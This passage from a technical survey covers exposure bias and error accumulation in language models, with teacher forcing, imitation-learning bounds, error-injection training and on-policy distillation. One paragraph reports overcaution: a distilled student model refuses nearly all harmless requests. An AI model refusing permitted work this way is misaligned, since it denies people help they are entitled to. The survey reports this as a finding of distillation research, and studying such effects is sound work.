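The table also leaves it unclear what the measure detects. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 draws more improbable tokens, so it should put more mistakes into the prefix, yet it has the lowest excess. The excess rises with repetition, and only greedy decoding and beam search depart from this pattern. Arora and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that exposure bias causes degenerate text. It could equally mean that the two GPT-2 models disagree most on repetitive prefixes, whatever produces them.

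### Why the two measurements disagree

Length explains part of the disagreement. If the excess under plain sampling grew linearly to 39 percent over 460 tokens, it would average about 5 percent over the first 60. That is not very far from the 1 to 3 percent that He and colleagues found with prefixes of up to 60 words. But they also saw no growth with prefixes of 80 and 100 words, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

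The studies also use different measures. He and colleagues use a divergence between next-token distributions that has an upper limit, while Arora and colleagues use KL divergence, which has none. A few prefixes can therefore dominate Arora and colleagues' average if the model gives almost no probability after them to a token that is likely under the stand-in.

The choice of stand-in also matters. He et al. generated the small network's training text with the large network, so the large network's distribution was correct by construction, even after strange prefixes. The fine-tuned GPT-2 used by Arora et al. only approximates human writers. It too learned by teacher forcing, so its predictions are least trustworthy after prefixes unlike anything people write, and the measure relies on those predictions.

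Both studies compare the model's prediction with how the stand-in for the human author would continue the same prefix. This does not test whether one false statement leads to another. After "Spiders have six legs and are", a good stand-in would also favor "insects", so the second falsehood would not count as an error.

Schmidt argued in 2019 that such disputes are really about generalization. On this view, exposure bias is a failure to generalize by some measure other than likelihood, and people usually don't state that measure. Suppose a model moves some probability from the sentences in a test set either to sensible sentences outside it or to nonsense. The test likelihood falls equally in both cases, but a reader would object only to the nonsense.

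Schmidt points out that a large enough model trained with teacher forcing can match its training texts exactly. The problem must then lie in how the model assigns probability to texts it has not seen. Methods that put generated or altered tokens into the prefix would then work as regularization, which is consistent with the gain in captioning from replacing words with random ones. Schmidt's view also suggests that two studies using different measures can disagree without either being wrong.

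Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) report in *DistillLens* that they reduced exposure bias, measured against length, without training on self-written text. Their student model learns from fixed texts by matching its teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. On five sets of instructions, a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters averaged 21.1 on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, compared with 17.2 for standard distillation and 21.3 for the best of three methods that train on the student's own text. Richer targets on fixed prefixes can apparently provide much of the benefit that people expect from self-written prefixes.

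### The chance of a text without errors

A much simpler argument has had more influence than either measurement. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long texts. If each token is wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

Suppose a model works out a sum in 142 characters and gets each character right 99 percent of the time. The chance that the whole calculation is right is 0.99¹⁴², or about 24 percent. A model whose average accuracy per character looks excellent during training would therefore get about three out of four such calculations wrong.

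The same formula gives the longest text for which the model succeeds with at least probability s. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

$$n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

| Error rate per token | Length for 50% success | Length for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

For small error rates, the length is close to −ln(s)/e, so a tenfold reduction in the error rate makes the model reliable over texts ten times as long. The formula therefore gives the accuracy needed for a given length and sets no fixed limit on what such models can write.

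The probability that a model generates a text without errors has little to do with exposure bias. Such a text has a correct prefix at every step, so the relevant error rate e is the rate on correct prefixes, as measured under teacher forcing. Two models with the same e have the same chance of making no mistakes, even if one collapses after its first mistake and the other recovers at once.

The result assumes that errors occur at a constant rate, are independent and cannot be recovered from. In practice the error rate varies from token to token, since most tokens are easy and a few require a decision. If all the errors in the 142 characters fall on ten hard ones, each wrong 14.2 percent of the time, the chance of success is 22 percent, almost the same as before. But doubling the text's length without adding hard characters would leave that chance unchanged, whereas the formula gives 6 percent.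 The error rate may also rise as errors enter the prefix, an effect later called self-conditioning.

Errors are not independent when some problems are harder than others. Suppose the model never errs on half of its problems and errs on 2 percent of the characters in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it now solves 53 percent of the problems instead of 24 percent, because its errors cluster in the same texts.

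The assumption that no error can be repaired matters most. If the model notices and corrects nine errors out of ten, the effective rate drops to 0.1 percent and the chance of success rises to 87 percent. The formula also overstates failure in open-ended writing, where a departure from the reference text often isn't an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan state the formula only for problems with a single correct response and count any deviation from it as failure.

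### How likelihood training limits drift

Teacher forcing uses only reference prefixes, yet it places a limit on how far a model's own texts can drift from human ones. Let P be the distribution of human texts of T tokens and Q the model's. By the chain rule, the probability of a text under each is a product, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over human texts gives

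$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim P}\Bigl[D\bigl(P(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Each term on the right is the model's expected loss at one position under teacher forcing, minus the loss of a perfect predictor. The left side is the KL divergence between the distribution of whole human texts and the distribution of whole texts the model writes under plain sampling. This divergence therefore exactly equals the sum of the model's excess losses on human prefixes.

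Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the divergence into a statement about texts:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of texts. If the excess loss is 0.0001 nats per token, the divergence over texts of 1,000 tokens is 0.1 nats, and the total variation is at most √0.05, or about 0.22. So if 5 percent of human texts contain a contradiction, at most about 27 percent of the model's texts do. The bound grows only with the square root of the length, and it holds even though the model generates each token from its own earlier output.

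With an excess of 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats, and the bound on total variation is √5, or about 2.2. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this length.

A model's perplexity alone is not enough to calculate the excess, because the loss also includes the unknown unpredictability of human text. But comparing two models gives a minimum for the worse model's excess. A Transformer that He et al. trained on half of the Wikipedia text had a perplexity of 27.8, and one trained on all of it had a perplexity of 24.0. The first model's excess was therefore at least ln(27.8/24.0), or about 0.15 nats per word. At that rate, the bound becomes useless after 14 words.

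A useless bound doesn't mean that errors accumulate. Suppose a model makes one recognizable slip per 100 tokens on average, regardless of the prefix. Almost every 1,000-token text will contain a slip, so the total variation will be close to 1 even though the error rate never rises. The same model could easily pass a test like He and colleagues'.

The order of the divergence also determines whose prefixes it is computed on. In D(P‖Q), people write both the prefix and the next token. The same derivation for D(Q‖P), which Huszár preferred, gives a sum in which the model generates both. Arora and colleagues measure a mixture in which the model generates the prefix and the human distribution supplies the next token. DAgger trains on the same combination. Low loss on human prefixes does not guarantee low loss on model-generated ones.

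### When the model can represent the target

The identity takes the excess loss as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask how fast that loss falls with more training data, and whether longer sequences need more demonstrations, as the εT² bound suggests.

Their theorem concerns cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is maximum-likelihood training. It measures the difference between two distributions over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance:

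$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\bigl(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\bigr)^2$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no sequence in common. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies, that the expert is one of them, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let R be the range of the total reward for a sequence. With n demonstrations, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

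$$8R\cdot\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the sequence does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 0.01, the shortfall is at most 1.5 percent of R, whether each demonstration has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

The proof avoids the earlier quadratic dependence on length by counting sequences in which the expert and the learner ever disagree, instead of counting steps. Both choose an action at each step, and they are in the same states until they first disagree, so the probability of any disagreement is the same whichever one is in control. A sequence with a disagreement loses at most R in reward, however badly the learner behaves afterwards. Training on whole demonstrations with the logarithmic loss makes such sequences rare.

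The shortfall can still grow with length. If every token can earn or lose a point, R grows with length, and the shortfall grows in proportion to length rather than to its square. The shortfall can also grow if the set of policies gets larger as sequences get longer. A fixed size is plausible for a Transformer, which uses the same parameters at every position, but not for a method that trains a separate policy for each step.

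Human authors are also not deterministic, because the same prefix has many good continuations. For an expert that chooses at random, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. The bound on the learner's shortfall relative to the expert shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound still does not depend on length if the total reward has a fixed range. If rewards add up token by token, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, and in the worst case access to an expert during training does not help.

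This last result is surprising, because DAgger was designed to improve on cloning over long sequences. Foster and colleagues find that interaction with the expert can still help for other reasons. They describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second step allows an easy correction of any first action. A learner trained by cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas one trained with DAgger can take a poor first action and learn the correction from a few examples.

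Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theorem. In a simulated walking task and the video game *BeamRider*, with rewards scaled to keep their range fixed, cloned networks did no worse relative to the expert as episodes became longer. The gap did grow with length in the only text-generation task, which required the network to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because longer bracket sequences required a more complex network to represent the expert, judging by the size of its weights. Many kinds of writing may have the same problem, since a longer text contains more unfinished points to keep track of.

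### When the model cannot represent the target

The favorable theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Language models are normally misspecified, meaning that no setting does, and so is a small student that imitates a large teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error can then grow with length. They construct problems in which the best available model is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² of the target, but maximum-likelihood training selects one whose squared distance is at least a constant times ε²T, where T is the length.

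For example, suppose one human text in a thousand is garbage, perhaps from a broken web page, and only two models are available.

- **Model 1** writes ordinary text perfectly, but gives each token of a garbage text a hundredth of its true probability.
- **Model 2** writes garbage 95 percent of the time and perfect ordinary text 5 percent of the time.

Model 1 is clearly better, because its distribution differs from the human one in only one text out of a thousand. But on a garbage text, its excess loss is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per token. If texts have 1,000 tokens, that is 4,600 nats per garbage text, or an average of 4.6 nats over all texts. Model 2 gives each ordinary text about a twentieth of its true probability, so its excess loss is about 3 nats per text, regardless of length. Maximum-likelihood training therefore selects Model 2. If texts had 100 tokens, Model 1's average excess loss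 would be only 0.46 nats, and training would select Model 1.

Real models can adjust their parameters gradually and would find a compromise between these extremes. The example shows only why length matters when no model fits every text. If the better model cannot represent a few texts, each of their tokens adds to its loss, and in long texts this can outweigh everything else. The damage comes from the training criterion, as Huszár suspected, not from errors accumulating while the model writes, and better prefixes would not repair it.

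Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether another method could do better. They measure a method by its approximation factor, the number C in

$$D_H^2(\text{learned},\text{target})\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(\pi,\text{target})+\text{statistical error}$$

where the statistical error vanishes as the data grow. For maximum likelihood, C can grow in proportion to length, and it is infinite if a model may give zero probability to something that occurs. When the teacher's probabilities are available, as in distillation, one can mix a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm. This prevents infinite losses but does not remove the growth with length.

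In theory, the ρ-estimator can achieve a constant C. It compares every candidate model with its strongest rival. For each training text, it takes the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole text and passes it through a function whose values stay between −1 and 1. In the example, a garbage text could then contribute no more to the comparison than any other text, so the method would choose Model 1. This comparison between rivals resembles adversarial training, although the estimator needs only human texts and generates none. Rohatgi and colleagues consider it impractical for large models because it requires a search over pairs of models and works with probabilities of whole texts.

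They also prove a limit on methods that work token by token, choosing the predictor for each position using only the target's behavior up to that position and the predictors already chosen for earlier ones. For any such method, C must grow at least in proportion to length in some problems, even with unlimited data. The limit also applies to some online imitation methods, including the one that trains a separate policy for each step on the states that the earlier policies reach, so training on self-written prefixes is not enough to avoid it.

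The theorem has limited practical significance. It assumes separate parameters for every position, whereas a Transformer shares parameters across positions. Also, in the problems that Rohatgi and colleagues construct for the proof, the best model's distance from the target is only 2 to the power of −T. For 100 tokens this is less than 10⁻³⁰, so a method could be a hundred times worse than the best model and the difference would still be too small to notice. They list finding a version with a larger distance as an open problem.

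Efficient algorithms probably can't eliminate C's growth with length. For a simplified class of language models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can make C nearly independent of length if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, an algorithm can still divide C by any chosen constant, but the computation required rises steeply with that constant.

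### A task that teacher forcing fails to teach

These results all concern how small prediction errors affect long texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which the prediction error is large from the start, even though the model has enough capacity and plenty of data.

The task is to find a path in a star-shaped graph, where several branches of equal length lead away from a central node. The path runs from the central node (the start) to the last node of one branch (the goal). The model receives the start, the goal and the connections in random order, and has to write the path. For example, if the start is 4, the goal is 9, and the connections are 5→1, 2→7, 4→5, 7→9, 1→3 and 4→2, the answer is 4, 2, 7, 9.

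Someone solving this by hand would start at the goal and work backwards, since only one connection leads to each node. Teacher forcing makes most of the answer easier to predict. Once the prefix contains "4, 2", the model can find the connection that begins with 2 and copy its other end without using the goal, and it can do the same for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

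Only the first node after the start requires finding the right branch, and by then the rest of the answer no longer helps the model learn to find it. To predict this node, the model has to trace the whole branch backwards internally, and one wrong step makes the result useless. The loss on a single token doesn't fall when the procedure is only partly correct. If the procedure has four steps and each could be any of ten operations, the model has to find one combination among 10,000, with no feedback until all four steps are right. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning takes time exponential in the number of steps.

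Two Transformers (a small one trained from scratch and a pretrained GPT-2) and Mamba, a network of a different design, learned 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the path about as often as they would have by guessing a branch, which is 50 percent of the time with two branches and 20 percent with five. Average accuracy per token hides this failure. With five branches and four nodes after the start, a model that guesses the first node and copies the rest gets 80 percent of its tokens right under teacher forcing but completes only 20 percent of the paths.

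To check the explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first node. In nearly all settings, the networks followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan then trained networks to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. This training still used teacher forcing, but each node could now be worked out from the one before it, and even small networks learned the task.

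In another version, they removed the cheat by replacing the answer in the prefix with a row of identical dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict the entire path from the graph alone. In most settings, the networks then failed to learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and also solved new examples. In one such case, the nodes near the goal became accurate first, which suggests that the network had learned the backward solution.

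Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but have not tested, that something similar affects stories. A writer may have to decide on a character's past before writing the conflict that this past will later resolve. A model trained with both the conflict and the past in its prefix can learn to write a fitting resolution without learning to plan one. When it generates a story, it may then invent conflicts at random and force an ending onto them.

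The error in the graph task occurs when the prefix contains only the problem, so it involves neither exposure bias nor accumulation. Showing the model how to continue from a wrong branch would not teach it to choose the right one. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program that checks and backtracks could extract a plan from such a model, since it has not learned one. Such a program could still find the path by trial and error. With five branches, ten independent guesses include the right one 89 percent of the time, but guessing becomes impractical when a problem requires many such choices in a row.

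## Showing models their mistakes without a reward, 2023 to 2026

Language models train on web text full of wrong sums, false claims and spelling mistakes, although the argument against teacher forcing often assumes that they train only on correct text. But web text seldom contains a mistake followed at once by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, attribute this to writers deleting the errors they notice, so the finished article does not show the correction. The errors that remain are mostly ones the author missed, and the author wrote the rest of the article as if they were true. A model can therefore train on many prefixes that contain errors and still learn only to build on those errors.

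Correct training text mainly lacks examples of good continuations from a faulty prefix. Developers can supply these without a reward by writing mistakes and corrections into the training text, or by using a stronger model to show how to continue from whatever the weaker model writes.

### Recovery from inserted errors

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured how often seven open models recover from an error in a solution they have begun. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. In a variant, all seven models continued the same altered openings, written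 by a different model. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH-500, which contains competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error in own opening | GSM8K, error in another's opening | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error in own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
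| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

On GSM8K, the three models below 30 billion parameters lost an average of 78 points when their own opening contained an error. The three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters lost an average of 45 points, and R1 lost 7. The models also differ in type, since QwQ and R1 are reasoning models. QwQ recovered from its own openings more often than two ordinary models twice its size. Silver and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes within one family.

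Some ordinary models explicitly corrected their own mistakes. In one solution, Llama 3.3 70B calculated overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 times and redid the calculation. Its training must have taught it to correct some mistakes, even though published text contains few corrections. Silver and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning amplifies an ability that strong models already have.

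QwQ did much worse when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues found that whether QwQ began to check its work depended on the style of the preceding text. A model that is well prepared for its own mistakes can apparently be badly prepared for someone else's, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about teacher forcing.

The smaller models' low scores show that one error usually persists to the end of a solution, much as in the worst case for imitation learning. They do not show that errors accumulate, because a model that starts from a wrong number and makes no further mistake still gets a wrong answer. Silver and colleagues warn that the errors they inserted may be easier to correct than a model's own.

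### Pretraining on mistakes and corrections

Ye and colleagues tested whether a model does better if its training text contains corrections. They used a synthetic dataset, iGSM, so they could be certain which steps were wrong. Each problem describes how several quantities depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in different rooms of a school. The solution works out one quantity per sentence. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so the main difficulty is the order of the steps.

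The typical mistake is to start a sentence with a quantity that cannot be computed yet. Once the model has written the quantity's name, it is part of the prefix and the model cannot remove it.

A model trained only on correct solutions already carried some information about such mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether a named quantity was ready to compute, and it was 99 percent accurate. On the model's actual mistakes, which are rare and harder to judge, it was right about 60 percent of the time. They then used the classifier during generation, deleting a sentence when it signaled an error and sampling a new one. This raised accuracy on one set of difficult problems only from 78 to 80 percent. Detecting an error is evidently easier than finding the right step, which resampling finds only by luck.

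For the main experiment they put the mistakes into the pretraining data. Before each step of a solution, a program inserted a premature quantity with probability p, followed by a special token that means "go back". It then repeated the draw, so a step could have several false starts. The average number of false starts per step is

$$p+p^2+p^3+\dots=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With p at 0.5, there is one false start for every correct step. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems. The table shows accuracy on problems harder than any in training. The medium model trained on problems with up to 15 operations, and the hard model on problems with up to 21.

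| Error rate p | Medium, 23 operations (%) | Hard, 32 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 87.2 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 94.8 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 |

Masking leaves the wrong tokens in the prefix but removes them from the loss, so that the model is not trained to produce them. Ye and colleagues tried it and found it unnecessary. Without masking, the model used the "go back" token fewer than 0.3 times per problem when p was 0.2, and two to four times when p was 0.5.

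Suppose two quantities are ready to compute, eight are not, and p is 0.5. Each of the two correct choices then has a probability of 0.25, while each of the eight wrong ones has about 0.06. A decoder that favors probable tokens will therefore nearly always choose correctly, even though half of the training examples at this point begin with an error.

It is less clear how the mistakes help. The examples may teach the model to recover after a false start, or they may teach it which quantities are not yet ready to compute and so prevent some false starts. With p at 0.2, the model solved about 14 more of every 100 medium problems. Up to 30 corrections per 100 problems would be enough to explain that gain, but the counts do not rule out the possibility that it came from fewer false starts.

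Error correction was hard to add after pretraining. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on correct solutions, using data with p set to 0.2 and LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. On the medium problems, the smallest LoRA version lowered accuracy from 77.7 to 63.3 percent, and the best raised it only to 79.3 percent. Fine-tuning all the parameters raised accuracy to 88.3 percent but used as many tokens as the original pretraining.

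Real solutions do not come with verified mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried a substitute that was easier to produce. A program took a quantity from a later sentence of a correct solution and inserted it as a false start, without checking whether it was really premature. With p at 0.2, accuracy on the medium problems was 91.0 percent, almost as good as with true mistakes. With p at 0.5, it fell to 61.1 percent, presumably because many of the supposed mistakes were valid steps.

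### Fine-tuning on injected errors

A year later, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) reported nearly the opposite result in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They took the idea of injecting errors from self-driving cars. The developers of a cloned driving policy had shifted the camera position at random during training and taught the policy to steer back, so that it wouldn't drift out of its lane.

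Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model trained only on correct solutions. The other trained on a set in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. Each error was followed by a one-sentence acknowledgment of the mistake and then the correct step. The loss covered the acknowledgment and the correction but not the error.

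The injected errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, they raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but did not raise it for Gemma 3.

To find out why the gains were small, Wu and colleagues cut off solutions right after the first error and let the trained models continue. Some of these errors came from the injection program, and the others were real errors made by the version trained on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94 percent of the injected errors but only 8 percent of the real ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognized 83 percent of injected errors and 20 percent of real ones. Qwen2.5 recognized 78 percent of real multiplication errors but corrected only 40 percent of them, compared with 99 percent of injected ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct a real error, it repeated the same wrong step.

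For multiplication, but not for Sudoku, Wu and colleagues checked whether the models missed real errors because the injected ones were unrealistic. They collected 100 solutions with real errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors at each point where a real one had occurred. The program reproduced the exact real error in 95 to 99 percent of cases. Gemma missed four out of five real errors, even though the program had reproduced 99 percent of them.

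A selection effect probably accounts for much of this. The program injects errors at random steps, most of which a competent model would get right, so the model can recognize the error because its own calculation gives a different result. Real errors occur where the model's calculation goes wrong, so repeating the calculation tends to confirm them. A model may therefore notice a wrong digit in one solution but miss the same digit in another, and a program that matches only the digits won't capture this difference. The recovery rates in Silver and colleagues' experiment may also be too high as a result.

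Qwen2.5 detects only 8 percent of its mistakes, so correcting them can hardly explain its 10-point accuracy gain on Sudoku. Some of the gain may have come from disturbing the training text, as with the random words in the 2015 captioning experiment.

Several differences could reconcile the two studies. Ye and colleagues' models saw mistakes throughout pretraining, while Wu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned finished models, and Ye and colleagues had found that light fine-tuning does not work. The error rates also differed. Wu and colleagues injected half an error per solution on average, or about 7 percent of the steps in a multiplication and 4 percent in a Sudoku. With p at 0.05, Ye and colleagues' gains were also modest, at 6 points on the medium problems and 3 on the hard ones.

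The kind of error may matter most. In iGSM, the model can make essentially one kind of mistake, which it can take back before it has calculated anything, and the injected mistakes were of that kind. Checking a long addition, by contrast, is about as hard as doing it. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because its moves are easier to check than to find. Two models did gain more from it, but their recognition of real errors still fell sharply. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

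Wu and colleagues conclude that a model needs practice on its own errors, and suggest that this is why reinforcement learning has worked better. Kumar and others had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when they introduced SCoRe. Their method uses reinforcement learning to teach self-correction. But a model can also practice on its own errors if another model supplies the corrections.

### On-policy distillation

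In ordinary distillation, every prefix comes from a person or from the teacher. On-policy distillation lets the student write:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes its next-token distribution at every position of that response.
3. An update moves the student's distribution at each position toward the teacher's.
4. The improved student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

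This is DAgger with a language model, the teacher, as the expert, so the targets always fit the text the student has written. The teacher can process a finished response in one parallel pass, without generating any text itself. It supplies a probability distribution for every token, whereas a reward is a single number for the whole text.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, give the objective in a general form they call GKD:

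$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_t\right]$$

Here π_S is the student, with parameters θ, and π_T is the teacher. The sampled responses count as fixed when computing the gradient, which keeps training close to ordinary maximum likelihood. D_t can be the KL divergence in either order. With every probability conditional on x and the prefix so far, the forward and reverse versions are

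$$D_t^{\text{forward}}=\sum_{v}\pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)},\qquad D_t^{\text{reverse}}=\sum_{v}\pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Suppose that after "Spiders have" the student gives "eight" a probability of 0.80, "six" 0.12 and everything else 0.08, while the teacher gives the same three 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If "everything else" is treated as one token, the forward divergence is 0.15 nats and the reverse is 0.30. The forward gradient lowers the softmax input of "six" by 0.11 times the step size, where 0.11 is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for that word. The reverse gradient lowers it by 0.26 times the step size, because the reverse divergence penalizes the student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely.

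Both versions relate to earlier work on exposure bias. The forward version measures almost the same thing as Arora and colleagues' accumulated error, with the teacher in place of the human author. The reverse version, applied to whole texts, is the divergence that Huszár recommended in 2015 but could not compute for human writing. It can be computed for a teacher model because the model assigns a probability to every text.

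### What training on the student's own text adds

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 to 800 million parameters that had already trained on reference answers. Averaged over the students, on-policy distillation produced 2.1 times as much improvement as the standard methods on summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school mathematics problems. In one test, a student distilled on its own summaries of 5 percent of the articles, without reference summaries, beat students distilled by other methods on all the articles with references.

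Their most useful comparison for studying exposure bias changed only the source of the prefixes, keeping the teacher and the divergence the same. Across the tasks, training on at least some student-written text beat training on fixed texts alone. On the mathematics problems, using only the student's solutions worked best, and accuracy generally rose as their share increased beyond a quarter.

This experiment isolated the effect of the prefixes more cleanly than earlier experiments with rewards did, but fresh samples differ from a fixed dataset in more than their mistakes. The student cannot memorize fresh samples because they are new in every round, whereas the mathematics dataset had only about 5,300 solutions. The result is good evidence that training on self-written prefixes helps, but it does not prove that the student learned to recover from errors.

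Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimized the reverse divergence over whole responses with a policy gradient. The reward for a token adds up the log ratios from that token to the end:

$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_T(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_S(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

This trains the student on the consequences of each token as well as on the token itself. For the table, GPT-4 scored the answers to 500 instructions, and each figure is the total score as a percentage of the reference answers' total. The teacher has 13 billion parameters in both columns.

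| Training of the student | OPT 1.3B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 52.6 | 73.0 |
| Teacher's probabilities on reference answers | 52.7 | 73.7 |
| Teacher's own answers | 51.0 | 73.6 |
| MiniLLM | 60.7 | 76.4 |
| (Teacher) | 70.3 | 79.0 |

Gu and colleagues also report lower exposure bias. But MiniLLM changes the direction of the divergence as well as the prefixes, and it adds a loss on ordinary pretraining text, so the table doesn't show how much the prefixes contributed.

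Small students learned to get high scores by repeating phrases, because the teacher is also subject to the self-reinforcement effect and assigns high probability to loops. Gu and colleagues suppressed this by sampling from a mixture of the two models' distributions, with 20 percent weight on the teacher's. They also corrected the summed reward for length, because it favored short responses and students trained without the correction began to give empty ones.

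### Choosing the objective

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) write in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that on-policy distillation is now a standard part of training language models. Developers use it to make smaller models, combine several specialized models into one, and let models learn from feedback on their own work. Strauss and colleagues analyze why the choice of objective matters so much.

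They trace some of the trouble with whole-response training to what they call a future agreement bias. At each step, the gradient is the same as if the student were imitating a distorted teacher:

$$\bar\pi_T(v)\propto\pi_T(v)\,e^{-K(v)}$$

where K(v) is the reverse divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations after token v. Suppose the teacher prefers token A to token B by 0.9 to 0.1. If the two models would disagree by 5 nats after A and not at all after B, the distorted teacher prefers B with a probability of 0.94. The student learns to steer toward places where it already agrees with the teacher, even if the teacher would rarely go there.

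Refusals are one such place, since they are short and similar to each other. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student this way on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The student ended up refusing nearly all the harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5 percent of them. Objectives that compare next-token distributions one prefix at a time, such as GKD's, avoided the problem. Loops and very short answers may have the same cause.

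The order of the divergence matters most for tokens the student rarely writes. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.0001 while the teacher gives it 0.9. The forward gradient raises the right token's softmax input by 0.9 times the step size. The reverse gradient raises it by only 0.001 times the step size, because it weights each token by the student's probability. Choshen and colleagues found a similar difficulty with policy gradients in 2019.

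Strauss and colleagues confirmed it on a programming task that required software interfaces published after the student's release. The student learned to use them with forward divergence but largely failed to with reverse divergence. When the student was already fairly competent, reverse divergence did as well as forward divergence or better. Forward divergence therefore looks more promising for a model that almost never stops to correct itself, provided that the teacher does correct itself.

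### When the teacher is unreliable

That condition is a weak point of the method. A teacher trained on ordinary text can steer the student away from "six" after "Spiders have", but once the mistake is in the prefix, the teacher may favor "insects" too.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this reversed exposure bias. The study used teachers with 32 and 120 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The teachers' predictions on student-written text differed from their predictions on their own text, and the difference grew with length. This is suggestive at best, because two correct solutions to the same problem also increasingly diverge. The teachers also gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. Under plain sampling, this must be true on average, however good the teachers' predictions are, because the average amount by which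 the student's log probability exceeds the teacher's is the reverse KL divergence, which is never negative.

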